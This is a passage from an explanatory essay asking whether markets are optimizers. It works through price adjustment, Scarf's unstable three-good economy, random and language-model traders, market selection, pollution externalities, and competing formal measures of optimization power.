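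Suppose Alice and Bob own 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms between them. Alice's satisfaction is 2 log P + log M, where P and M are her numbers of peppers and mushrooms, and Bob's is log P + 2 log M. If Alice starts with 50 of each and Bob with 10 of each, they trade until a pepper is worth about 1.6 mushrooms. If an outsider then offers one pepper for one mushroom, someone will accept. If Bob instead starts with 50 of each and Alice with 10, a pepper ends up worth about 0.6 mushrooms, and nobody will accept the same offer. The totals are the same in both cases, so no single ranking of the totals can explain both responses.

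Wentworth's critics answer that we should rank complete allocations instead of totals. It is not odd for a market to treat a gain for Alice differently from a gain for Bob.

Wentworth replies with two offers. Under the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Under the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although accepting both would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off. No cycle of trades can drain this market's resources, because each participant has consistent preferences. But the market passes up a guaranteed gain that a single agent with a utility function (a number for every outcome, higher for preferred ones) would take.

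The critics answer that sensible people would accept both offers, after which Alice would hand Bob a pepper and each would be one pepper ahead. Wentworth notes that this requires a side deal at something other than the market price. The critics expect capable traders to push hard for such deals, and think they could gain even without them. For example, if chance will decide whether Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1 or the reverse, the two can agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes. But the critics concede that many real systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding exploitation, which is enough to support Wentworth's description of existing markets.

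A market that acts only when everyone involved agrees behaves as if it ranked one allocation above another when nobody loses by the change, and left all other pairs unranked. It doesn't move in either direction between unranked allocations, which matches the gaps in the Pareto ranking. Whoever calculates the target-narrowing score therefore has to supply the ordering that the formula uses. The basin-of-attraction definition needs no ordering, but it does require the market to reach its target.

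### A price that finds its level, or doesn't

The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras imagined an auctioneer who calls out a price, learns how much people would buy and sell at it, and raises or lowers it until the two amounts match. No one trades before then. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes this procedure, called tâtonnement ("groping"), as a make-believe stand-in for how markets reach equilibrium. It still gives the market a definite rule for how the price changes.

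Suppose buyers demand 100 − 2p units at price p and sellers supply 3p. The two are equal at a price of 20, where 60 units change hands. At any other price, excess demand is 100 − 5p, which is positive below 20 and negative above it. If the auctioneer changes the price by a fraction a of excess demand, the next price is

p + a(100 − 5p)

and the distance from 20 is multiplied by 1 − 5a in each round.

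With a = 0.1, the distance between the price and 20 halves each round. Starting at 10, the auctioneer calls 15, then 17.5, then 18.75. If somebody calls out a wrong price halfway through, the following rounds halve that error too, much as a thermostat corrects its own errors. The basin contains every price from zero upward, and the target is a small interval around 20. If the baseline spreads prices evenly between 0 and 50, and prices are ranked by closeness to 20, ten rounds from a price of 10 score about 11 bits.

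With a = 0.5, the distance grows by half in each round and changes sign. From 18, the price goes to 23, 15.5, 26.75, about 9.9 and about 35.2, and the next step would take it below zero. If the auctioneer doesn't let the price go below zero, buyers demand 100 units at zero and sellers offer none, so the next price is 50. At 50, sellers offer 150 units and buyers want none, so the price drops back to zero and keeps alternating between 0 and 50.

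Any price other than exactly 20 leads to this cycle, and the price returns to the cycle after a disturbance. The market therefore meets the basin-of-attraction definition, with a target set of two prices at which no one can trade. Buyers and sellers have the same preferences as before, and the auctioneer still raises the price when there is a shortage; only the size of the response has changed. If demand is positive at the starting price, the price settles at 20 when a is below 0.4 and moves away from 20 when a is above 0.4.

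The market is much easier to retarget than a ball in a valley, because one line in a tax law can change the clearing price. If the government imposes a tax of 10 on each unit sold, sellers supply 3(p − 10) and the clearing price becomes 26, with 48 units sold. With a = 0.1, the error still halves in each round, so the market approaches the new price as reliably as it did the old one.

### Three prices that chase one another

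With many goods, the price of each good affects demand for the others. *On the Stability of the Competitive Equilibrium, II* (1959), by Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz, proves that prices still converge if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good raises demand for every other. The result requires prices to adjust smoothly, which rules out the overshooting in the example with one good.

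When goods are substitutes, the price that is highest relative to its equilibrium level falls. For example, that price might be twice its equilibrium level. If every other price were doubled too, incomes would also double, nobody would change their purchases, and all markets would clear. But the other prices are less than double their equilibrium levels, so buyers switch to those goods, and supply of the overpriced good exceeds demand. By the same reasoning, the price that is lowest relative to its equilibrium level rises. The gap between the highest and lowest relative prices is therefore a Lyapunov function, and it shrinks to zero.

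Herbert Scarf's *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) describes an economy in which prices can fail to converge to equilibrium. It has three goods, A, B and C, and three consumers who each own one unit of a different good. The owner of A wants equal amounts of A and B, the owner of B wants equal amounts of B and C, and the owner of C wants equal amounts of C and A. Extra units of one good are of no use to them without the other. All markets clear when the three prices are equal.

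Suppose C costs $2 and the others $1. The owner of C has $2 to spend and buys two thirds of a unit each of C and A. The owner of B buys a third of a unit each of B and C, and the owner of A buys half a unit each of A and B. The totals are:

| Good | Price | Demand | Supply | Price then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 7/6 | 1 | rises |
| B | $1 | 5/6 | 1 | falls |
| C | $2 | 1 | 1 | stays the same |

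Only the price of C is out of line, but at first nothing corrects it. Later A costs twice as much as each of the other two, then B does, and then C again. If each price changes in proportion to the excess demand for its good, the product of the three prices and the sum of their squares both stay constant. The prices must therefore follow a closed loop, as the shares of rock, paper and scissors do. A disturbance generally moves them to a different loop, so the basin-of-attraction definition excludes this market, even though it has a Pareto-efficient equilibrium.

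The consumers in Scarf's model take every price as given and buy what suits them best, so Sunder is wrong to attribute Scarf's result to strategic behavior. The instability comes from how the consumers' demands combine. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that an economy of perfectly rational consumers can have almost any pattern of total excess demand, so rational consumers do not guarantee stable prices.

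Whether prices converge also depends on which goods consumers own at the start. If each consumer instead starts with the one good she doesn't want, at the same prices there is too little demand for C and too much for A and B. All three prices move toward equilibrium, and they converge from any positive starting point.

Scarf's loops can also occur in a real market, without the imaginary auctioneer, though so far the evidence comes from a laboratory economy designed to produce them. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues gave people the preferences in Scarf's example and had them trade directly with one another at whatever prices they could agree on. When the theory predicted a loop, average prices moved around the equilibrium in the predicted direction. When the experimenters distributed the goods so that the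 theory predicted convergence, prices moved toward the equilibrium.

### Traders who choose at random

The experiments closest to the LessWrong test use the double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Many stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith reported that prices in such auctions quickly approach the clearing price, even though each trader knows only their own value or cost.

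Sunder describes how he and Dhananjay Gode came to replace human traders with programs. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many blamed on program trading, Sunder taught a course in which students wrote programs to trade with one another. The students wanted their instructors to enter a program too, so Gode and Sunder wrote a strategy in one line of code. A seller asks for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and its value. The program has no memory, doesn't learn, and has no rule for getting a better price.

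Twelve copies of this program, six buying and six selling, earned around 99% of the possible surplus, about the same as the students did. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for one. Their 1993 paper, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compares these "constrained" traders with others that may also bid above their value or ask for less than their cost. Across five markets, the constrained traders earned an average of about 99% of the possible surplus and the unconstrained ones about 78%.

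In Tubaro's market with five units, traders who ignore their own values and costs eventually exchange all five, so the total surplus is 5 however they are paired, or 33% of the maximum. Forbidding trades at a loss raises the average to 73%, even if traders meet at random. The auction improves the pairing further. Buyers with high values tend to bid high, and the auction gives priority to the highest bid, so they are likely to trade early, as are sellers with low costs. As these traders leave, the range of possible prices narrows, and the last trade tends to be close to the clearing price.

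Random bidding isn't always so efficient. Suppose one buyer values a unit at $1, one seller has a cost of zero, and a huge number of other sellers have a cost of 50 cents. In each round the buyer bids a random price up to $1, each seller asks a random price between their cost and $1, and the bid is matched with the lowest ask. One of the 50-cent sellers will always ask for almost exactly 50 cents. The zero-cost seller makes the sale 60% of the time, yielding the full surplus, and a 50-cent seller makes it 40% of the time, yielding half. Expected efficiency is therefore 80%, which Sunder reports is roughly the minimum for models of this type.

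In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker argued that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". He considered consumers who choose at random from what they can afford. If consumers with $100 each divide it at random between bread and everything else, they spend $50 on bread on average. That buys 10 loaves at $5 each but only 5 at $10, so average demand falls as the price rises, even though no one is trying to economize.

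Gode and Sunder described their constraint as a form of market discipline, because a trader who makes losses can't settle its accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market enforces such a rule. An exchange may stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it has no information about how much she values the good and no reason to stop her from overpaying. Traders refuse losses on their own. Since the unconstrained traders perform much worse, part of the efficiency must come from the traders.

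This objection is sound, and it limits what we can conclude from the random traders about the LessWrong test. The experiment removes planning, learning and the pursuit of the best price, but each trader still has a value or cost that limits which deals it will make. Very little optimizing by individuals is enough to produce a nearly efficient allocation. But the participant who said that a market needs something like preferences was right, because without that limit the trades would have no connection to who values what.

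Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that prices don't converge without some form of learning. They measured the standard deviation of prices within each trading period. The median was 8.53 for the constrained random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that use past bids and asks to estimate which offers will succeed.

Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* shows that even the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that one can predict the gap from probability theory. Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of $50 and five buyers each have a value of $100. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to $50, but random traders make deals anywhere between $50 and $100. All five buyers get their unit, so the allocation is perfectly efficient, but the average price is well above the equilibrium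 price.

Random models can still be useful for real markets. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) used data from the London Stock Exchange to test a model in which orders arrive at random. Simple laws derived from the model relate the rate of arrival to properties of the market. But traders who can learn would not keep choosing at random. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find strategies that make more money in a market of simple traders that do not learn.

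### Traders told to maximize profit

Gode and Sunder's result suggests that the rules of a market matter more than the sophistication of its traders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) restates this as a general lesson for market design. Two other studies from 2026 used language models as traders, and their results cast some doubt on this lesson.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Smith's double auctions with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, a clearing price of $2.00 and six trades at equilibrium. They told each model to maximize its profit and ran every market ten times, with five rounds each time. In Smith's original experiment, the typical deviation from the clearing price shrank from 11.8% in the first round to 3.5% in the fifth. The fifth-round deviation was much larger for all three models, at 28.1% for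 Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

The smallest model's markets were also the most efficient, rising from 79% to 91% of the possible surplus. GPT-5.4's markets achieved between 36% and 67%. Its traders kept improving their offers by one cent and rarely accepted a deal until bids and asks had almost met. Each round ended after 300 turns, often before they had agreed. The experiment shows that a trader's effort to get the best price can delay trades that would benefit both sides. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have produced more trades, so these markets might still become efficient with more time. Gode and Sunder's random traders don't have this problem, because they never hold out for a better deal.

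Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, changed the rules and kept the traders the same. Four buyers value a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The efficient outcome is three trades with a total surplus of 120. Averages over four language models were as follows:

| Rules | Share of possible surplus | Trades per round |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids and asks, matched centrally | 88.6% | 2.55 |
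| Double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Random pairs bargain | 56.4% | 1.91 |

If random pairs traded whenever they had something to gain, they would realize 84% of the surplus on average. The bargaining pairs therefore lost about a third of that surplus by failing to agree. Only central matching realized more than 84%. Yet prices in the bargaining market were closer to the clearing price than under any other rules, so prices near the clearing price are no evidence that the right trades are happening.

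Both the rules and the traders affect how much of the surplus a market realizes. Gemini 2.5 Flash realized 100% of the surplus with central matching and 35% in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 realized 64% and 81%. Chupilkin's study is small, with one set of values and costs and no real money at stake. Still, its results don't fit the idea that a double auction will produce an efficient allocation no matter who the traders are.

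### Do markets select for profit?

Markets might also optimize over a longer period by removing firms that perform badly. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that economists can predict which kinds of firm will survive without assuming that any of them maximizes profit. He imagined thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Eventually, the only travelers still driving will be on that road, although none of them chose it for its gas. Milton Friedman used similar reasoning in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms act as if they maximized profit.

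This resembles natural selection, but firms reproduce poorly. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that firms differ and some fail, but that a successful firm can't copy itself as a bacterium can. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. If the best firms could copy themselves exactly, their descendants would presumably have taken over whole industries, but large differences in efficiency persist. Bankruptcy is also a crude signal. It gives one bit of information about a firm that may have made millions of decisions, and doesn't identify the bad ones.

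The same essay calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine" because it compares offers that people or firms have to come up with first. This is a fair description of how a market finds a price, but it doesn't settle whether the market optimizes. Natural selection doesn't think up mutations either, but its results count as optimization under the target-narrowing definition.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) examines Friedman's idea in a model of a whole economy. When firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, selection favors those that maximize profit, but the economy doesn't necessarily approach an efficient allocation. In a fixed environment, profitable firms would grow and unprofitable ones shrink, but in a whole economy that growth changes prices, and therefore which firms are profitable. The paper gives examples in which the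 allocation never becomes efficient. The first welfare theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes an economy in which every firm already maximizes its profit.

In an earlier paper on financial markets, *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Blume and Easley found that selection need not favor rational traders either. Suppose traders can bet at even money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A trader who knows the odds and wants to maximize her expected wealth will stake everything on heads at every toss. Her expected wealth grows by 20% per toss, but she has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses. Another trader wrongly believes that the chance of heads is 55% and stakes a tenth of his wealth on heads each time. His wealth typically grows by about 1.5% per toss, so he is far more likely to survive despite his mistake.

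Selection here favors a high long-run growth rate rather than accurate beliefs or the highest expected profit. In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni later found conditions under which markets do favor accurate forecasters. His traders are equally patient, choose how much to save, and can insure against every possible event. The market selection hypothesis therefore holds in some economies and fails in others, and what a market selects for depends on details such as how people save and whether firms can borrow.

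### What society wants

A market can clear, with every profitable trade between buyers and sellers completed, and still leave society worse off than it could be. Suppose that in the earlier market, which clears at a price of 20 with 60 units sold, making each unit causes 10 worth of pollution damage to neighbors. Buyers and sellers together gain 1,500 and the neighbors lose 600, so the net benefit is 900. If only 48 units were sold, buyers and sellers would gain 1,440 and the neighbors would lose 480, for a net benefit of 960.

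The market still moves toward 60 units, and returns there if someone briefly disturbs the price. The pollution doesn't change the basin or the target set, because the neighbors don't trade. An ordering that covers only buyers and sellers ranks 60 units highest, but one that also includes the neighbors ranks 48 highest. The first welfare theorem doesn't apply to this market, because the theorem assumes that no one's purchases harm anyone else.

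The tax of 10 described earlier would reduce sales to 48 units. Legislators who know the damage could choose it for that reason, and they would then be aiming at the result. They would still have to decide how much the neighbors' losses should count and who should get the revenue. The auctioneer's rule includes neither decision, and under the same tax it would lead to 48 units even if the legislators had never heard of the pollution and only wanted the money.

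## What the different verdicts depend on

The table gives the verdict on each main case under both definitions and the assumption each verdict depends on. For the target-narrowing definition, the verdicts are based only on the formula for optimization power, not on Yudkowsky's two further conditions.

| Case | Target-narrowing definition | Basin-of-attraction definition |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome pump with twenty coins | Yes, 20 bits, if the baseline is the pump switched off | Yes, if ending up in the target set is enough; no, if the coins must approach it step by step |
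| Ball in a valley | Yes, 10 bits, if the baseline is random placement; no, if it includes gravity and friction | Yes, if there is friction |
| Bottle cap | Yes, about 2.6 × 10²⁶ bits, if the baseline is an open bottle | No, if the basin includes only states that lead to the target |
| Cooling rock | Yes, 10 bits, if a state is a temperature; no, if it lists every particle | Yes, if a state is a temperature; no, if it lists every particle |
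| Thermostat | Yes, 4.3 bits, if the baseline is the unheated room | Yes, if the heater is strong enough for the weather |
| Useful gene variant | Yes, 6.6 bits, if the baseline is genetic drift and selection makes the takeover certain | Yes, if at least a few copies survive each setback |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Unclear, because "beats" is circular and can't serve as the ordering | No, if wins and losses balance exactly |
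| Market price | Yes, 11 bits, if the baseline spreads prices evenly from 0 to 50 | Yes, but the target is the clearing price only if the price adjusts in small steps |

The definitions disagree most clearly about the bottle cap, which keeps water in a tiny space but never brings any back. They also disagree about the ball if the baseline includes gravity and friction, because the ball is then expected to reach the bottom, but it still returns there after a kick. In the other cases, the assumptions usually matter more than the choice of definition.

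### An impact that astronomers predicted

People disagree most about the baseline. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, a LessWrong post, asks whether an asteroid optimizes when it hits a planet. If astronomers predicted the impact years ahead, it was not improbable, so it seems to score close to zero. The same problem arises for people. Many readers would call Elon Musk a powerful optimizer, but a good enough forecaster would not have been surprised by his companies' success.

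One reply is that the right comparison is a world without the asteroid, where the collision would not have happened. Another is that "improbable" means improbable under some prior distribution, since anything that has happened has a probability of 1 afterward.

Neither reply settles the asteroid's score, which depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world without the asteroid, the probability of this impact is zero, so the asteroid's optimization power is infinite, as is that of any stone that hits something. If the baseline is instead an asteroid that passes the Earth at a random point no farther away than the Moon, about one path in 3,600 leads to an impact, ignoring Earth's gravity, so the impact scores about 12 bits.

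Flint's definition excludes the asteroid, whatever anyone predicted, because nothing brings it back on course after a push. A push that changes its speed by 3 centimeters per second ten years before impact moves it roughly 9,500 kilometers off course, which is more than the Earth's radius.

In a longer version of this dispute, in the comments beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one critic finds it strange that programmers who write an optimization algorithm could stop it from being one just by knowing where it will end up. Alex Altair gives the reply described earlier, that the surprise is hypothetical. The critic also objects that nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is here" predicts the world. Altair answers that the formula is a measure, not a definition. Length measures how much of an object there is, but having length is not what makes something an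 object. Similarly, he defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering, and the bits measure how far it has moved.

Another critic imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The formula gives the first vastly more bits. It also doesn't reflect that a taco is harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, unless the default distribution accounts for location. This critic concludes that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem.

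The most useful answer in the thread concerns a robot that tidies a room. Suppose you give the room a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. If you learn more about the room and lower that probability to 1/4,096, the score rises to 12 bits. Anyone who objects to counterfactuals can run a controlled experiment instead, by preparing the same messy room twice and adding the robot only once.

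The experiment replaces an observer's confidence with frequencies that anyone can check, which addresses the complaint that the score only describes somebody's knowledge. But the experimenter still has to decide what to remove, which is easy for the pump, the thermostat and the bottle cap. A researcher can remove natural selection by letting randomly chosen individuals breed. For the ball, the experimenter could remove the slope, the friction or both, and each choice gives a different baseline. Backups that take over for the removed part, as in Filan's Go example, also distort the comparison.

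Abram Demski identifies a related difficulty in *Meaning and Agency*, which is quoted in a comment beneath *Optimisation Measures* (2023). A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict the arrival. The natural baseline for comparison is a driver who turns at random. But if Yudkowsky sampled drives from his own beliefs, the turns would vary and every drive would still end at the airport, because he believes his friend is competent. To get the random baseline, he has to set aside that belief and keep all his others. Demski suspects that a general method for doing this would have to detect agents first. If so, the score could be used to check a suspected agent, but not to find one.

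In *Draft*, Altair accepts that the baseline depends on what one wants to measure. He imagines a planet hidden by clouds, where space probes land and roll to the bottoms of craters. Someone who has seen only the clouds expects each probe to stay roughly where it lands, so they are surprised to find the probes clustered together. For a rocket that carries samples back to Earth, he suggests three baselines: any position between the planets, any outcome that releases the same energy, or any orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site. The rocket's return is less surprising when the baseline assumes more.

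### Targets chosen afterward

Once a process has finished, anyone can declare its result to be the target. *Defining optimization* compares this to the fact that any series of choices fits some utility function. Yudkowsky's compression condition limits this by requiring a supposed preference to save more bits than it takes to state.

A short calculation shows why this works against luck. Suppose we allow only orderings that someone can describe in at most k bits, in a language fixed beforehand. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) such descriptions. For any one ordering, the chance of scoring at least s bits by luck is at most 2^(−s). The chance of scoring that well on any of them is therefore below

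2^(k+1−s)

If 30 coins are tossed and each ordering must have a description of at most 10 bits, the chance of scoring 30 bits by luck on at least one allowed ordering is less than one in 500,000. An ordering that singles out a jumbled sequence would normally need a description of about 30 bits, so it would not be allowed.

The condition allows uninteresting targets. For example, "as warm as the surrounding air" is a very short description, and the rock reliably fits it. To exclude the rock, we need Yudkowsky's other condition, that no simpler description leaves out optimization. Compression also doesn't determine which ordering to use when several are short, as with the two rankings of how to share ten loaves.

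Altair's later *Draft* on inferring what a system minimizes treats this as a problem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. He points out that orderings of infinite sets can have different shapes. The usual ordering of the integers has no lowest element, but if we order them by absolute value, zero is lowest. A process that reduces absolute value can therefore reach zero and have nowhere lower to go, while a process moving down the usual ordering can continue forever.

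This difference matters for Flint's definition. A commenter on his essay imagined someone who always tries to travel faster, so that no set of speeds is the target. Flint agreed that his definition can't handle goals like this, which is also the difficulty with Lenski's bacteria. But he worried that if we replaced the target set with an ordering, we could always find an ordering that made a given system an optimizer. He considered requiring the ordering to have a compact description, but found that "quite dicey".

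The problem of choosing a description remains even when the target set is fixed. Another commenter considered a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. The program does the same trivial job whether the variable has 8 bits of memory or 64, but it narrows 256 states to one in the first case and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states to one in the second.

For some feedback systems, there may be physical evidence about whether a target belongs to the system or to the observer. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that typical feedback mechanisms don't keep a variable constant. A revised version, *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models*, adds that the feedback loop in a steam engine's governor can't hold the engine at a precise set point. Under a heavier load the engine needs more steam, but the governor lets in more steam only when the engine runs more slowly, so the engine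 settles at a lower speed. Systems that do hold a precise set point have a different causal structure. For example, a controller can add up its past errors and keep adjusting the steam until the error is zero. The engine then returns to the same speed under different loads, so there is a better case that the set point is a property of the machine.

### Is the market an optimizer, or part of one?

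Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so traders, goods and trading rules together form an optimizing system if prices return to their target after a disturbance. Calling the market an optimizer in Dovetail's sense adds the claim that one part of that system, such as the trading rules, is responsible for the result. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* warns that there may be no such part, and therefore "no one" to say which states are better.

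A commenter on Flint's essay suggests that an object solves a task if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for that task's target. By this test, the auctioneer solves the task of finding the clearing price when the price adjustments are small enough, and the thermostat solves the task of keeping a room warm. But Filan's liver also solves the task of increasing his bank balance, since adding it to a body without one lets him earn money. The commenter concedes that accounting programs would pass too, because people who use them get the accounts right reliably.

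The test therefore identifies parts that a system needs, but that is not enough to identify an optimizer. Asking which part can redirect the system is more informative. For the heated room, the dial is an obvious answer. For the market, both a tax and a change in what buyers want move the clearing price. Both the rules and the traders are clearly parts of an optimizing system, but there is no good reason to credit either alone.

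*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by Abel and colleagues, makes a more general argument of this kind about agency. To decide whether a system is an agent, one has to adopt a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a set of causal variables, or something similar, for deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions
- a principle for deciding whether it meaningfully pursues a goal
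- a choice of which changes in behavior count as adaptation

The paper calls these commitments arbitrary and concludes that agency is relative to them. For example, the boundary determined whether the thermostat's behavior was active or passive.

The same reasoning applies to optimization, since the table's verdicts also change with the boundary, the variables and the target. But some frames are more useful than others, so "arbitrary" goes too far if it suggests they are all equal. Including the heater lets us predict how the room will respond to an open window, whereas drawing the boundary around the thermostat and the kitchen sink doesn't help. Once someone has chosen a frame, whether the room returns to the target temperature is a matter of fact.

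### Giving credit only for movement

Altair's definition of optimization as movement up an ordering combines parts of both definitions. Like Flint, he looks at how a system changes over time, but he keeps Yudkowsky's ordering and measures the change in bits. Let pₓ be the baseline probability of a state at least as good as x. In *Draft*, the relative optimization from state x to state y is

Ω(y|x) = log₂(pₓ/p_y)

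This is the optimization power of the final state minus that of the starting state. A ball that rolls from the rim of the 10-meter valley to within half a centimeter of the lowest point gets 10 bits, as before. If it starts 5 centimeters from the lowest point, where pₓ is already 1/100, it gets only 3.3 bits. A ball that starts at the bottom and is kicked up the slope gets a negative score until it returns.

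This solves the bottle cap problem. The water is in the bottle before and after, so pₓ equals p_y and the score is zero. But a thermostat that keeps an already warm room warm also scores zero, even though the room would have gone cold without it.

Altair allows the baseline to change with time, which gives the thermostat some credit. Suppose a room is at 20°C, and the baseline at first spreads its temperature evenly between 19°C and 20°C. Hours later, the baseline is an unheated room, with its temperature spread evenly between 0°C and 20°C. If we rank temperatures by closeness to 19.5°C, pₓ is 1 and p_y is 1/20, so holding the room at 20°C now scores 4.3 bits. But the same change restores the cap's enormous score, since without the cap the water would have spread through the room by then, so no choice about time alone separates the thermostat from the cap.

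We also can't tell from an ordering alone which of two paths is better optimized. Suppose one system passes through states ranked 1, 9 and 2, and another through states ranked 3, 4 and 5, where higher is better. The first has the higher maximum, but the second has the higher minimum and median. We can't compare averages, because the ordering doesn't give the distance between ranks. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) therefore doubts that a definition based only on orderings is very useful. It suggests Altair's measures as one solution, since they add a probability distribution. Dovetail agrees that comparing optimization strength usually takes more than an ordering.

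### Six requirements that leave little room

*Optimisation Measures* tries to find a formula by first stating what it should do. It compares a default distribution over outcomes, p, with the distribution that an action produces, pₐ. Instead of an ordering, it uses a utility function u, which also says how much better one outcome is than another. Six of its requirements are exact:

1. Small changes in the distributions or utilities change the score only slightly.
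2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. The score is zero if expected utility stays the same.
5. Higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
6. The score of a mixture of two distributions is the corresponding average of their scores.

The seventh requirement is informal: the measure should be interesting and not weird. The essay proves that any measure with the first six properties is just the expected value of a rescaled utility function. An example is

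(E_pₐ[u] − E_p[u]) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

where E means the expected value and x₁ and x₂ are two fixed outcomes, the first better than the second. This tells us how much expected utility has risen, in units of the gap between x₁ and x₂. The essay finds that uninteresting, because it adds almost nothing to expected utility.

Yudkowsky's formula breaks the first, fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A gamble with even chances of the best and worst outcomes has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average score, 0.79 bits.

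This is a serious fault if the sizes of the utilities mean something, as they do for someone choosing between gambles. It matters less for the ball or the thermostat, since an ordering of positions or temperatures doesn't include expected utilities. Altair makes the same distinction in the comments beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, saying that optimization needs only an ordering, whereas agents need utilities to choose actions with uncertain results. His own 2012 proposal did use utilities. It divides the rise in expected utility by the size of the original expected utility, so a rise from 10 to 20 scores 1. Adding 90 to every utility reduces the score to 0.1, even though it doesn't change which outcomes are better or by how much.

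Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, suggested giving up the sixth requirement. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would do at least as well as the action did:

min D(p‖p′), over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_pₐ[u]

Here D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/p′(x)) is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. An action that changes the world drastically for a small gain gets credit only for the smallest change that would have achieved the same gain. A matching formula covers actions that make things worse.

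If a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 by default, the formula gives 0.74 bits for raising the chance of 1 to 90% and 2.3 bits for raising it to 99%. Oddly, it gives infinitely many bits for making 1 certain, because 0 is then impossible under p′ but still possible under p. Swapping p and p′ avoids this and gives exactly 1 bit for certainty, the value Yudkowsky gave for his world-saving switch.

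With the swap, the outcome pump causes only the smallest disturbance sufficient to hit its target, because it rules out the histories that miss the target and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If it resets time unless twenty coins land heads, that disturbance is 20 bits. A disturbance that is minimal in this statistical sense can still be violent, as the exploding gas main shows.

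### Freezing one part

J Bostock takes a different approach in *Mathematically Defined Optimization Captures a Lot of Useful Information*. His measure needs no ordering and no baseline distribution. It applies to a causal network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Let p be an earlier variable, f a later one, and A some part of the network. Then

Op(A; p, f) = −log[(df/dp with A free to vary) / (df/dp with A frozen)]

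The numerator is how much f changes when p changes slightly. The denominator is how much f would change if A could not respond. If A's response cancels most of the change, the ratio is small and the score is high.

Suppose a heater can vary its output smoothly and gives 0.7 kilowatts more for each degree the room cools. The room loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than outdoors. If the outdoor temperature drops by one degree, the room eventually cools by one degree when the heater's output is held constant, but by only an eighth of a degree when the heater can respond. The score is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

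The measure gives the cap zero bits because the cap stays the same wherever the water is, so holding the cap fixed makes no difference. The score is zero whenever A doesn't depend on p, so optimization requires A to gather information about p. Touchette and Lloyd's bound similarly connects information with control.

Bostock's measure names a part of the system, A, and so also addresses what is doing the optimizing. But someone still has to choose A, and whether the rolling ball counts as an optimizing system depends on that choice. If A is the ground under the ball, the score is zero, since the ground has the same shape wherever the ball is. If A is the ball's velocity and it is frozen, a ball released a centimeter farther to the right stays a centimeter farther to the right. When the velocity is free to respond, that difference halves about every seven seconds, so the score rises by roughly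 one bit each time.

The measure is also local, because it is based only on tiny changes. If the window is wide open and the heater already runs at full power, the heater can't respond to slightly colder weather, so it scores zero, even though the room would be ten degrees colder without it.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski questions what Yudkowsky means by a "space of possibilities". Demski uses "selection" for processes that construct a candidate, find out how good it is and then try another. One example is simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. He uses "control" for processes that act in the one situation they are in and can't go back to try something else, such as a missile's guidance system.

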